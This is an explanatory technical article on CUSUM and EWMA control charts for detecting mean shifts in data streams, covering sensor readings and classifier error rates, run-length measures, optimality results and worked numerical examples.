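# CUSUM and EWMA control charts for detecting change in data streams

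## What a change detector has to do

Cumulative sum (CUSUM) and exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) control charts detect a change in the average of a series of measurements while the measurements are still coming in. Each chart uses a short formula to update a running statistic with every new measurement, and raises an *alarm* when the statistic crosses a threshold. Statisticians devised both charts in the 1950s to inspect factory output. Operators of machine-learning models now also use them to monitor error rates, inputs and outputs, largely because the running statistic takes very little memory however long the stream becomes.

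A change detector receives observations one at a time. Up to some moment they come from one distribution, the *baseline*, and after that they come from a different one. The person running the detector does not know when the change will come, or whether it will come at all, and has to decide after each observation whether to raise an alarm or wait for the next. These charts describe the baseline by its mean and standard deviation. Quality engineers call a process that is still on its baseline "in control", even if it performs poorly, as with a machine that turns out 10% scrap every day for years.

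*gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Python package for change detection, uses readings from sound sensors in the plant rooms of buildings, which house heating and ventilation systems. Each sensor took one reading a minute for about two years, or around a million readings. The level is around 90 decibels when the system runs and around 70 when it is off. Suppose that the readings of a running system vary around 90 with a standard deviation of 2 decibels (an invented figure). A *shift* is a lasting change in the mean, usually measured in baseline standard deviations, written σ, so that changes in decibels, millimetres and error rates can be compared on one scale. The system switching off is then a shift of 10σ, which is easy to see on a plot. A worn bearing that adds 2 decibels is a shift of 1σ, which is much harder to see because individual readings routinely vary by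 that much.

A classifier, meaning a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, also produces a stream if each prediction is scored 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) treats this *error stream* as a series of tosses of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability p. Its mean is p and its standard deviation σ is √(p(1 − p)). For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, σ is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. If the error rate rises to 13%, the model makes 30% more mistakes, but the mean shifts by only 0.03/0.3 = 0.1σ. Even a doubling to 20% is a shift of only a third of a σ. Changes that matter a great deal to a model's users can therefore be tiny when measured in σ, the scale that matters for a chart.

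*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses *concept drift* broadly, for a change over time in the distribution of a model's inputs, its labels or the relation between them. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a change in the probability of each label given the input.

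Nobody can observe that relation directly, as Iovine and his co-authors point out, so a detector has to infer drift from something measurable, usually a rising error rate. A falling error rate is no cause for alarm. A detector that watches the error rate will miss drift that leaves it unchanged. Ross and colleagues set such cases aside as very rare and, for accuracy, harmless. They are right about accuracy, but under the broad definition these cases need not be rare, because inputs can move to a region where the model happens to be just as accurate.

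### False alarms and delay

A detector can fail by raising a *false alarm*, when nothing has changed, or by taking too long to raise an alarm after a real shift. The number of observations between the shift and the alarm is the *delay*. Moving the threshold improves one and worsens the other. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), includes a simulated stream whose mean rises by 0.1σ at observation 500, too little to see by eye. A CUSUM with its threshold at 2 raised the alarm 60 observations after the shift. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have shortened the delay, but it also produced a false alarm at observation 112.

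The result from this single stream was lucky. By a standard approximation, threshold 2 has an average delay of about 250 observations over many such streams and gives a false alarm about every 1,000 observations. Threshold 1 cuts the average delay to about 90 observations but gives a false alarm about every 190.

Detectors are usually judged by averages of this kind. *ARL0*, the average run length with no change, is the mean number of observations until a false alarm. *ARL1* is the mean number until the alarm when the shift is present from the start. It depends on the size of the shift, so it is meaningful only for a stated size. (Both also depend a little on whether the chart has just started, the zero-state case, or has already run for a long time on baseline data, the steady-state case.) A good detector has a large ARL0 and a small ARL1. Both are counted in observations, not time, so the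 delay of 60 in the simulated stream would be two months for a daily measurement and one second for a sensor that takes sixty readings a second.

An alarm is hard to interpret without the ARL0. Ross and colleagues give the example of a detector that flags five changes in a stream of 500 observations. If the detector gives a false alarm every 100 observations on average, an unchanging stream would be expected to produce five alarms, so there may have been no drift. If it gives one every 5,000, the expected number of false alarms is 0.1, and the five changes are probably real. Ross and colleagues complained that most drift detectors of the time gave users no way to know which case applied.

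### The Shewhart chart

The oldest control chart is also the simplest. According to ASQ, the American Society for Quality, Walter Shewhart proposed it in a memorandum of 16 May 1924, while working for the Bell telephone company. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reproduces the memo, which is about inspection reports on the percentage of defective apparatus. The same kind of chart could track a classifier's percentage of wrong predictions.

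A Shewhart chart compares each observation with two fixed limits, usually 3σ above and 3σ below the baseline mean, and raises an alarm if the observation falls outside them. Because the chart doesn't use earlier observations, its ARL0 is easy to calculate. If the observations are independent and normally distributed, each has the same probability q = 0.0027 of falling outside the 3σ limits while the baseline holds. The first false alarm comes at observation t if the first t − 1 observations fall inside the limits and the next falls outside, which has probability q(1 − q)^(t−1). The ARL0 is the mean of this distribution, 1/q, or about 370 observations.

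The time to the first false alarm varies widely around this average. Half of all such charts give one within 257 observations, and one in ten within 39. For the sound sensor, which takes one reading a minute, an ARL0 of 370 means a false alarm roughly every six hours, or some 2,700 over the two years. Limits at 4σ would reduce that to one every eleven days, but the chart would then take an average of 741 minutes to detect the worn bearing's 1σ shift, compared with 44 minutes at 3σ.

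A fair comparison between charts therefore starts by setting them all to the same ARL0. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) uses an ARL0 of 500, which puts a Shewhart chart's limits at 3.09σ. The Shewhart chart then takes 54.6 observations on average to detect a shift of 1σ, because the upper limit is only 2.09σ above the new mean, 1.83% of normal observations lie beyond it, and 1/0.0183 is 54.6. An EWMA chart with the same ARL0 takes 10.9. At 0.5σ the Shewhart chart takes 201 observations. The Shewhart chart's disadvantage shrinks as the shift grows (it takes 7.26 observations at 2σ and 2.15 at 3σ), and no other chart does better for very large shifts. Xie and colleagues cite proofs that, for a given rate of false alarms, the Shewhart chart gives the best chance of an alarm at the very observation where the change occurs.

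The Shewhart chart has trouble with a 1σ shift because it tests each observation separately. Lucas and Saccucci give a simulated sample of 19 observations, ten from the baseline and nine with the mean about 1σ higher. All nine later values are above the baseline mean, by 0.5σ to 2.6σ. If the mean had not shifted, all nine would be above it about once in 500 samples. None of them reaches 3.09σ, so the Shewhart chart raises no alarm, but the EWMA chart raises one at the 16th observation, the sixth after the shift.

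Engineers have long added extra rules to the chart, such as an alarm after eight observations in a row on the same side of the mean. These rules catch small shifts sooner but also cause more false alarms. Champ and Woodall calculated in 1987 that using the best-known set of four rules together lowers the ARL0 from 370 to about 92.

The chart does not work on an error stream if it plots predictions one at a time. A wrong prediction has the value 1, which is above the upper limit, p + 3√(p(1 − p)), only if the baseline error rate p is below 0.1. Every mistake therefore triggers an alarm at a baseline of 9%, and none does at 11%. The usual solution is to group the predictions, say by the hundred, and plot the proportion wrong in each group. At a baseline of 10%, that proportion has a standard deviation of 0.03, so the upper limit is 19%. But each point then requires a hundred predictions, and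 the chart still tests each group separately.

### Testing the whole history again

Running an ordinary statistical test on the entire history after every observation uses the past data that the Shewhart chart leaves out, but it has two problems.

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when it is run once, but the chance rises when the test is repeated on accumulating data. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* quotes 1969 calculations by Armitage and colleagues that put it at 14.2% after 5 looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. If testing continues indefinitely, a false positive is certain. Medical trials handle this by dividing a total allowed error rate among the planned looks, but a sensor stream has no last look. An alternative is to make the test stricter over time. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (Moen, 2025) uses a critical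 value that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. This is a stricter requirement than a large ARL0, which allows false alarms and limits only how often they occur.

The test also needs more computation as the stream grows. Because the time of the change is unknown, the test has to split the history at every possible point, compare the means before and after, and take the largest difference, suitably weighted. It also has to keep the whole history in memory, since the change could have happened at any point. At the millionth reading of the sound sensor, the test makes 999,999 comparisons before the next reading arrives, and about 500 billion over the whole series. Moen and colleagues note that processing an observation eventually takes longer than the time between observations. For this reason, *High-dimensional,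 multiscale online changepoint detection* (2020) uses the word "online" only for algorithms whose computation and storage per observation do not grow with the length of the stream.

A *recursive* statistic meets that requirement. Its new value depends only on its old value and the newest observation, so the detector can discard each observation after the update, and every update takes the same amount of work. Unlike the statistic on a Shewhart chart, it retains information from earlier observations.

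E. S. Page published the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart in 1954. It adds up deviations from the baseline mean, subtracting a fixed allowance each time, and resets to zero whenever the sum would turn negative, so a run of small deviations in one direction builds up to an alarm. Page also defined the average run length and interpreted it as a measure of cost, from false alarms when quality is good and from scrap produced before anyone intervenes when quality is poor. In 1959, S. W. Roberts introduced the geometric moving average, now called the EWMA, which averages all observations so far with weights that shrink by a constant factor with age. Roberts found its run lengths by simulation. Lucas and Saccucci computed them with a Markov chain, and wrote in 1990 that quality-control analysts had largely neglected the EWMA.

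The recursion is less general than testing every split, which can detect a shift of any size. As Moen observes, Page's method requires both the baseline distribution and the distribution after the change to be known in advance. People running a sensor or a classifier rarely know the second, so in practice the user chooses a shift size to detect. The chart is then quick to detect shifts near that size and slower for others.

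The gap in computing has also narrowed since Page's day. Moen's method tests only a selection of past moments, spaced more widely further back, and at the millionth observation it has 38 candidates to test. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) gives an algorithm that runs the full test exactly, and its average amount of computation per observation stays constant. Both methods need much more bookkeeping than a chart that stores a single number.

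## Running a CUSUM chart

Small deviations build up when they are added together in a running total, z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ, where zᵢ is the i-th observation minus the baseline mean, divided by the baseline standard deviation σ. If the mean shifts upward by δ (in units of σ), the total climbs by δ per observation on average, so a change too small to see in any single reading appears as a slope in the total.

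The total also wanders when nothing has changed. After n baseline observations its standard deviation is √n, which is 10 after a hundred observations and 100 after ten thousand. It eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

Page's chart corrects this in two steps. It first subtracts a fixed amount, the *reference value* k, from every deviation. With k = 0.5, the baseline total falls by 0.5 per observation on average, and only a shift larger than k makes it tend to rise. With this step alone, the chart would take longer to detect a shift the longer it had been running. After 1,000 baseline observations the total would be near −500, and a shift of 1σ, which raises it by 0.5 per observation on average, would need about another 1,000 observations to bring it back to zero. The chart therefore also sets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. A negative total means only that recent data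 look like the baseline, so discarding it loses no useful information.

The upward chart is therefore

Uₙ = max(0, Uₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k), with U₀ = 0,

and it raises an alarm when Uₙ exceeds the threshold h. To catch a fall in the mean, the downward chart reverses the sign of the deviation:

Dₙ = max(0, Dₙ₋₁ − zₙ − k), with D₀ = 0.

A two-sided CUSUM runs an upper and a lower chart and raises an alarm when either exceeds h. The false alarm rates of the two charts add, so together they have about half the ARL0 of each alone.

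For the sound sensor, with a baseline of 90 decibels and a standard deviation of 2, k = 0.5 corresponds to one decibel. Readings above 91 raise the upward sum and readings below 89 lower the downward sum. Readings of 92, 95, 90 and 93 deviate from the baseline by 1, 2.5, 0 and 1.5 standard deviations, which takes the upward sum to 0.5, 2.5, 2.0 and 3.0. The downward sum stays at zero.

### Twenty samples, step by step

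Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture notes from the University of the Aegean, works through a simulated series of twenty samples of five observations each. The first ten samples come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the last ten from one with mean 0.2. The standard deviation of a mean of five observations is √5 times smaller than that of a single observation, so the shift is 0.2 × √5, or about 0.45, on the scale of the standardised sample means. The chart has k = 0.25 and h = 5.597, which gives an ARL0 of 200 samples.

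| Sample | Standardised mean | Plain total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 1.29 |
| 3 | −0.13 | 1.65 | 0.90 |
| 4 | −0.94 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −0.91 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 2.25 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 4.33 | 3.40 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 5.32 | 4.14 |
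| 13 | 2.90 | 8.22 | 6.79 |

(Some entries differ by 0.01 from what the rounded figures would give.) The first sample adds 1.34 − 0.25 = 1.09. At sample 4 the sum would drop to about −0.3, so it is reset to zero, and it stays there through sample 7. Samples 8 to 10 happen to be above the mean, so the sum is already 1.57 when the shift begins. Three samples later it is 6.79, which is above the threshold, and the chart raises an alarm. A Shewhart chart with 3σ limits raises no alarm, because the largest of the twenty values is 2.90. The first sample after the sum was last zero, sample 8, gives a rough estimate of when the change began, but it is three samples too early.

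An alarm after three samples is much faster than usual for this chart. By the standard approximation, a chart with these settings that starts from zero takes about 22 samples on average to detect a shift of this size. The ten values after the shift average 1.38 instead of the expected 0.45, and an average that high occurs about once in 600 sets of ten.

### Where the formula comes from

Subtracting a constant and resetting at zero both follow from a general principle. Suppose the user knows the probability density f₀ of an observation before the change and the density f₁ after it. The *log-likelihood ratio* of an observation x, log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), is positive if x is more probable after the change and negative if it is more probable before. For any two distributions that differ, the average of this ratio is negative before the change and positive after it.

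If the change began at observation j, the evidence for it at observation n is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios from j to n. Nobody knows j, so take the largest of these sums over all possible starting times, and take zero if every one of them is negative. This seems to require the whole history, like the test that splits the data at every point. But each new observation adds the same amount to the sum of every earlier starting time, so the starting time that was ahead stays ahead. The exception comes when its sum falls below zero, and then the better guess is that the change has not begun yet. One number is therefore enough:

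Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ))).

The shortcut requires a single fixed f₁. If the detector has to estimate the size of the shift, each possible starting time has its own best estimate. A new observation then adds a different amount to each sum, so the recursion no longer works.

For normal data with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean shifts from 0 to δ, the log-likelihood ratio is δ(z − δ/2), which is positive when z is closer to δ than to 0. Dividing by δ gives z − δ/2, which is Page's increment with k = δ/2. The reference value k is therefore half the shift the user wants to detect, and the common default of k = 0.5 suits a shift of 1σ. The division also rescales the threshold, so a threshold b on the log-likelihood scale corresponds to h = b/δ. For example, Xie and colleagues simulate a stream with a shift of 0.1σ and use a threshold of 2, which corresponds to h = 20 in units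 of σ.

Page developed the chart from Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a 1940s method for deciding between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. The test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the sum reaches an upper limit, which favours one hypothesis, or a lower limit, which favours the other. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, describes Page's idea as running this test repeatedly, restarting it whenever the result favours the baseline and raising an alarm the first time it favours the change. Page set the lower limit at zero by intuition, and later proofs showed that zero is the best choice.

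A Shewhart chart is a special case of a CUSUM chart. With h = 0 and k = 3, the upward sum raises an alarm at the first observation more than 3σ above the mean. Since k is half the target shift, Bourazas concludes that a Shewhart chart with 3σ limits is tuned to a shift of 6σ.

### A CUSUM for an error stream

The same recipe works for a classifier's error stream. Suppose the baseline error rate is 10% and the user wants to detect a rise to 15%. A wrong prediction is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 times as probable after the change as before, and the logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. A correct prediction is 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 times as probable, and its logarithm is −0.057. Dividing both by the difference between them, 0.463, puts the chart in Page's form, with each observation scored 1 or 0 and

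k = 0.057/0.463 ≈ 0.124.

Each error adds 0.876 to the sum and each correct answer subtracts 0.124, so about seven correct answers cancel one error. If the sum starts at zero, an error raises it to 0.876, three correct answers lower it to 0.504, a second error raises it to 1.380, and seven more correct answers lower it to 0.512.

In this chart, k is the error rate at which the sum neither rises nor falls on average. It is 12.4%, just below the midpoint between 10% and 15%. The sum tends to fall by only 0.024 per prediction at an error rate of 10% and to rise by only 0.026 at 15%. Even if the error rate rose to 12%, the sum would still tend to fall.

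With a threshold of 10, this chart gives a false alarm about every 10,000 predictions and takes about 310 predictions on average to detect the rise to 15%. In that time the model makes about 15 more mistakes than it would have at its old rate. A Shewhart chart that groups predictions by the hundred, and raises an alarm when a group contains 18 or more errors, has about the same ARL0 but takes about 420 predictions to detect the same rise. If the error rate jumps to 20%, the CUSUM detects it in about 120 predictions.

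### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Textbooks often call the CUSUM optimal, but any claim of optimality needs a rule for summarizing a detector's delays as a single number. The delay depends on when the change comes and on what the data looked like just before. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, point out that for a given ARL0 no detector has the smallest average delay at every possible time of change.

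Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, defined the *worst-case delay* as the largest average detection delay over all possible change times and all sequences of observations that might precede the change. A detector is optimal in Lorden's sense if no other detector with at least the same ARL0 has a smaller worst-case delay.

The worst-case delay of a CUSUM equals its zero-state ARL1. The past affects the chart only through the current value of the sum, and the average delay is longest when that value is zero, which is where a new chart starts. Other charts need not have this property.

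Lorden's result uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation that comes from the distribution after the change:

KL = ∫ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence for the change one observation provides on average. For a shift of δ standard deviations in normal data, it is δ²/2, which gives 0.5 for a shift of 1σ and 0.005 for a shift of 0.1σ. For the error stream, it is 0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057, or about 0.012. Lorden proved that as the required ARL0 grows, the smallest worst-case delay any detector can achieve approaches log(ARL0)/KL, and that the CUSUM achieves it.

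A CUSUM is equivalent to starting a separate test at every observation, with each test adding up log-likelihood ratios from there on, and raising an alarm when any test's sum reaches log(ARL0). With no change, each test has a probability of at most 1/ARL0 of ever reaching this limit, and Lorden showed that the first alarm then comes after at least ARL0 observations on average. After a change, the sum of the test that started with it grows by KL per observation on average, so it needs about log(ARL0)/KL observations to reach the limit. The harder half of the proof shows that no other detector can do better.

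The formula is most useful for seeing how the delay scales. Doubling the ARL0 adds log 2/KL to the delay, which is 1.4 observations at a shift of 1σ but 139 at 0.1σ. The formula estimates the delay itself poorly because the approximation is accurate only at very large ARL0. For the error stream with an ARL0 of 10,000, it gives a delay of about 750 predictions, but the actual delay is 310.

Fifteen years later Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the approximation. The CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay at every ARL0, large or small. (Strictly, as Xie and colleagues note, the exact result is for a version that lets the sum go negative and resets it one step later. With any threshold above zero the two versions raise their alarms at the same moment.)

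The CUSUM does not have the smallest zero-state ARL1 among all charts with the same ARL0, though Bourazas's lecture notes, like many other accounts, state the theorem that way. A CUSUM with a head start can have a smaller zero-state ARL1. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (Lau and Gandy, 2012) mentions this variant, due to Lucas and Crosier, in which the sum begins at a value such as h/2 instead of zero. For an upward chart with k = 0.5 and an ARL0 of 500, the ordinary CUSUM takes about 9 observations on average to detect a 1σ shift that is present from the first observation. The chart with the head start takes fewer than 6, even with h raised slightly to restore the ARL0. If the shift comes a thousand observations later, the head start has worn off, and the higher threshold makes this chart slightly slower than the ordinary one. Its worst-case delay is therefore longer, as the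 theorem requires.

The misreading affects how people compare charts. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, reviewed a large family of newer charts, many of which feed the output of one chart into another. They found that the comparisons favouring these charts relied on zero-state run lengths, a weak competitor, or both. One chart they discuss plots the average of all data since monitoring began. It is very good at detecting a change present from the start but very slow to detect later changes, because the accumulated baseline data dilute the new observations.

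Statisticians disagree about whether to minimise the worst-case detection delay. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed averaging the delay over the possible histories before the change and taking the worst case only over when the change occurs. By that measure, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which sums the likelihood ratios for all starting times instead of keeping the largest, can do better than the CUSUM. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a comparison in which the CUSUM was faster for early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts for late ones.

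Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, defends Lorden's criterion against the usual complaint that it is too pessimistic. He argues that the milder criteria also assume that the moment of the change is independent of the data observed so far. In some applications the events that trigger a change also affect the readings, so Lorden's criterion is appropriate. By the same reasoning, simulations that place the change at an arbitrary moment tend to favour detectors designed around the independence assumption. This defence seems fair for machinery, where wear may affect both the readings and the time of failure. It is weaker when the cause lies outside the stream, as when a supplier changes a data format overnight.

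The theorem also assumes a stream with no fixed end. *Optimal Sequential Tests for Monitoring Changes in the Distribution* (2019) treats a series that stops after 60 observations, with a shift of 0.2σ and an ARL0 of 40. In that setting, a CUSUM with a constant threshold is not optimal by Lorden's measure.

### When the assumed distributions are wrong

Lorden and Moustakides both assume that observations are independent and that the user knows the distributions before and after the change. The recursion still runs if the user guesses the distribution after the change wrongly, and the resulting loss of performance can be calculated.

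Cooper and Meyn (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, study charts that add some function F(x) of each observation, which need not be the true log-likelihood ratio. The chart works as long as F has a negative mean before the change and a positive mean, m₁, after it. After the change, the sum climbs by m₁ per observation on average, so the delay is roughly the threshold h divided by m₁. For a given F and h, the ARL0 depends only on the baseline distribution. It grows roughly like e^(vh), where v is the positive number for which the baseline average of e^(vF) equals 1, so a larger v permits a lower threshold for the same ARL0. The delay is therefore about log(ARL0)/(v·m₁). In Lorden's setting, v·m₁ cannot exceed KL, and it equals KL when F is the true log-likelihood ratio or a multiple of it.

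For normal data with reference value k and a true shift of δ, v is 2k and m₁ is δ − k, so the quantity to compare with δ²/2 is v·m₁ = 2k(δ − k). When ARL0 is large, a chart with k = 0.5, which is tuned to a 1σ shift, takes about 12% longer than a chart with the ideal k to detect a true shift of 0.75σ, about 80% longer for 0.6σ, and about a third longer for 2σ. If the true shift is 0.5σ or less, the sum has no upward drift and reaches the threshold only through a chance run of high values. In an example from Bourazas, an upward chart with k = 0.5 and an ARL0 of 200 needs about 56 observations on average to detect a shift of 0.25σ.

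Guessing too small a shift is therefore safer than guessing too large a one. A chart tuned to half the true shift takes a third longer than it should to detect the change, whereas one tuned to twice the true shift has no drift after the change. *Change Detection Algorithms* lists three choices for the design shift: the smallest possible, the most likely, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. Choosing the smallest guards best against losing the drift, but it slows detection when the change is large.

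Errors about the baseline affect false alarms. In the same chart with an ARL0 of 200, if the mean stays the same and the standard deviation doubles, the average time to an alarm falls to about 15 observations. The alarm reflects a real change, but in the standard deviation rather than the mean. Sensor glitches can also cause false alarms. With k = 0.5 and h = 4.389, which gives an ARL0 of 500, a single reading 5σ above the mean adds 4.5 to the sum and sets off the alarm on its own. Such a reading is almost impossible under the normal distribution that the formula assumes, so it counts as strong evidence of a shift. But if the sensor produces occasional wild readings both before and after the change, the true log-likelihood ratio of such a reading is close to zero.

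## Running an EWMA chart

An EWMA chart also stores a single number, but that number is an average rather than a sum, so it stays on the scale of the data. Each new observation xₙ pulls the average part of the way towards itself:

Zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)Zₙ₋₁, with Z₀ equal to the baseline mean.

The *smoothing weight* λ, above 0 and at most 1, is the weight of the newest observation. The chart raises an alarm when the average Zₙ leaves a band around the baseline mean. For the sound sensor, with a baseline of 90 decibels and λ = 0.25, readings of 92, 95, 90 and 93 give averages of 90.5, 91.6, 91.2 and 91.7.

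*Constructing EWMA Charts*, a manual page for the statistical software SAS, rearranges the formula as Zₙ = Zₙ₋₁ + λ(xₙ − Zₙ₋₁). In this form, the old average Zₙ₋₁ is a forecast of the next observation xₙ, and the new average is that forecast plus a fraction λ of the forecast error.

### The weights

Replacing Zₙ₋₁ by its own formula, then Zₙ₋₂ by its own, and so on back to the start, gives

Zₙ = λxₙ + λ(1 − λ)xₙ₋₁ + λ(1 − λ)²xₙ₋₂ + … + λ(1 − λ)ⁿ⁻¹x₁ + (1 − λ)ⁿZ₀.

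Each observation has 1 − λ times the weight of the one after it. With λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128, 0.1024 and so on, starting from the newest observation. These weights and the weight on the starting value Z₀ sum to 1. Old data never drop out completely, but after 20 observations Z₀ has a weight of only about 1%.

In some later charts, the weights do not decline steadily as observations age. The "double EWMA" feeds the output of one EWMA into a second one. With λ = 0.2 in both, the newest observation has a weight of 0.04 and the one three steps earlier has 0.082. Knoth and colleagues object that a weight should not grow as the observation ages. They found that the double chart has no advantage over a plain EWMA whose λ gives it a similar memory.

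### The limits

If the observations are independent with standard deviation σ, the variance of Zₙ is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The squared weights form a geometric series too, which adds up to

Var(Zₙ) = σ² · λ/(2 − λ) · [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁿ].

The chart places its limits L standard deviations of Zₙ above and below the baseline mean, where L is the *limit multiplier*. The term in square brackets starts small and approaches 1, so the exact limits widen over the first observations and then settle at

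μ₀ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)),

where μ₀ is the baseline mean. With λ = 0.25, L = 3 and σ = 1, the exact limits are ±0.75 at the first observation, ±0.94 at the second, ±1.03 at the third and ±1.13 from about the tenth on. Many charts use the final value of ±1.134 from the start, which saves a calculation and gives a chart with straight lines.

The constant limits make a new chart slow to react. With the settings above, the first observation must be more than 4.5σ from the baseline mean to raise an alarm, compared with 3σ under the exact limits. With λ = 0.05 and L = 2.615, it must be more than 8.4σ away, compared with 2.6σ. The exact limits reach 90% of their final width after 3 observations when λ is 0.25 but only after 17 when λ is 0.05, so the choice of limits matters most when λ is small.

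Stefan Steiner found that a chart with exact limits detects early shifts much sooner, especially at small λ, and that the limits work much like the head start for a CUSUM. The draft international standard, ISO's *Statistical Methods in Process Management* (2014), strongly recommends them. They slightly reduce ARL0, since narrower early limits can only add alarms. Published tables of L usually assume constant limits.

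### What λ does

At λ = 1 the average is the newest observation, so the chart is a Shewhart chart. As λ falls towards 0, the weights become nearly equal over a long stretch of past observations, and according to lecture notes from Montana State University, the chart then performs much like a CUSUM.

Three measures express λ as a length of memory. The half-life is the number of observations after which a weight has halved. The average age is the weighted mean age of the data, (1 − λ)/λ. The equivalent window is the number of observations in an ordinary moving average with the same variance as the EWMA. A moving average of w observations has variance σ²/w, and setting this equal to the EWMA's long-run variance, σ²λ/(2 − λ), gives w = 2/λ − 1.

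| λ | Half-life | Average age | Equivalent window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 19 | 39 |
| 0.10 | 6.6 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.20 | 3.1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |

For the sound sensor, λ = 0.05 therefore amounts to averaging over about 39 minutes. The Python library pandas accepts any of the three measures in place of λ, under the names "halflife", "com" and "span". Its function starts the average at the first observation rather than the baseline mean, so to reproduce the chart, the user has to put the baseline mean at the front of the series and set "adjust" to false.

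### Nineteen observations, step by step

Lucas and Saccucci ran an EWMA chart with λ = 0.25 and L = 3 on 19 simulated observations whose mean shifts upward after the tenth. For a baseline with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, these settings give constant limits of ±1.134 and an ARL0 of 500. Over the first ten observations, the EWMA stays between −0.54 and 0.25.

| Observation | Value | EWMA |
|---|---|---|
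| 10 | −0.9 | −0.135 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.198 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.274 |
| 13 | 2.6 | 0.855 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 0.817 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 0.887 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.166 |
| 17 | 1.4 | 1.224 |
| 18 | 1.9 | 1.393 |
| 19 | 0.8 | 1.245 |

At observation 11 the EWMA is 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × (−0.135) = 0.198. Its largest jump comes at observation 13, where the value 2.6 is 2.33 above the previous EWMA and raises it by a quarter of that difference. The alarm comes at observation 16. The newest value contributes 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.50 to the EWMA at that point, the 2.6 from three steps earlier contributes 0.27, the other four values since the shift together contribute 0.42, and everything from before the shift subtracts 0.02.

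### Choosing λ and L

With L fixed at 3, the ARL0 of an EWMA chart rises as λ falls. SAS's run-length table for constant limits gives an ARL0 of 370 for λ = 1, 503 for λ = 0.25, 842 for λ = 0.1 and 1,384 for λ = 0.05. With a small λ, successive values of the EWMA are nearly the same, so it has fewer independent chances to cross a limit. To keep the ARL0 fixed, L has to fall along with λ.

Lucas and Saccucci give a procedure that starts from the user's needs. Fix the ARL0, then fix the size of shift that the chart has to detect quickly. Their tables give the λ and L with the smallest ARL1 at that shift. The last step is to look up the delay at other shifts and check that it is acceptable there too. For normal data, an ARL0 of 500 and constant limits, the best settings are:

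| Shift to detect | λ | L | ARL1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.05 | 2.616 | 28.7 |
| 1σ | 0.12–0.15 | 2.858–2.907 | 10.2 |
| 2σ | 0.36–0.37 | 3.044–3.047 | 3.51 |
| 3σ | 0.66–0.70 | 3.084–3.086 | 1.86 |

Where the table gives a range of λ, every value in it does about equally well at the target shift. Lower values do better at smaller shifts and higher values at larger ones.

The best λ grows with the shift because of a trade-off between speed and noise. After a shift of δ, the mean of the EWMA moves towards δ, covering a fraction 1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ of the distance in m observations. A large λ makes it move quickly but needs wide limits. With λ = 0.25 the upper limit is 1.134, so after a 1σ shift the mean of the EWMA levels off below the limit, and random variation has to carry the EWMA the rest of the way. With λ = 0.13 the limit is about 0.76, and the mean of the EWMA reaches it after ten observations,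 close to the average delay of 10.2 in the table. A 3σ shift is large enough that averaging over many observations only delays the alarm.

The final step of the procedure is a comparison like this one, again from Lucas and Saccucci and with an ARL0 of 500 throughout:

| Shift | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.10 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.40 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 84.1 | 106 | 170 | 224 | 321 |
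| 0.5σ | 28.8 | 31.3 | 48.2 | 71.2 | 140 |
| 1σ | 11.4 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 30.6 |
| 2σ | 5.23 | 4.36 | 3.61 | 3.52 | 4.54 |
| 3σ | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 1.88 |

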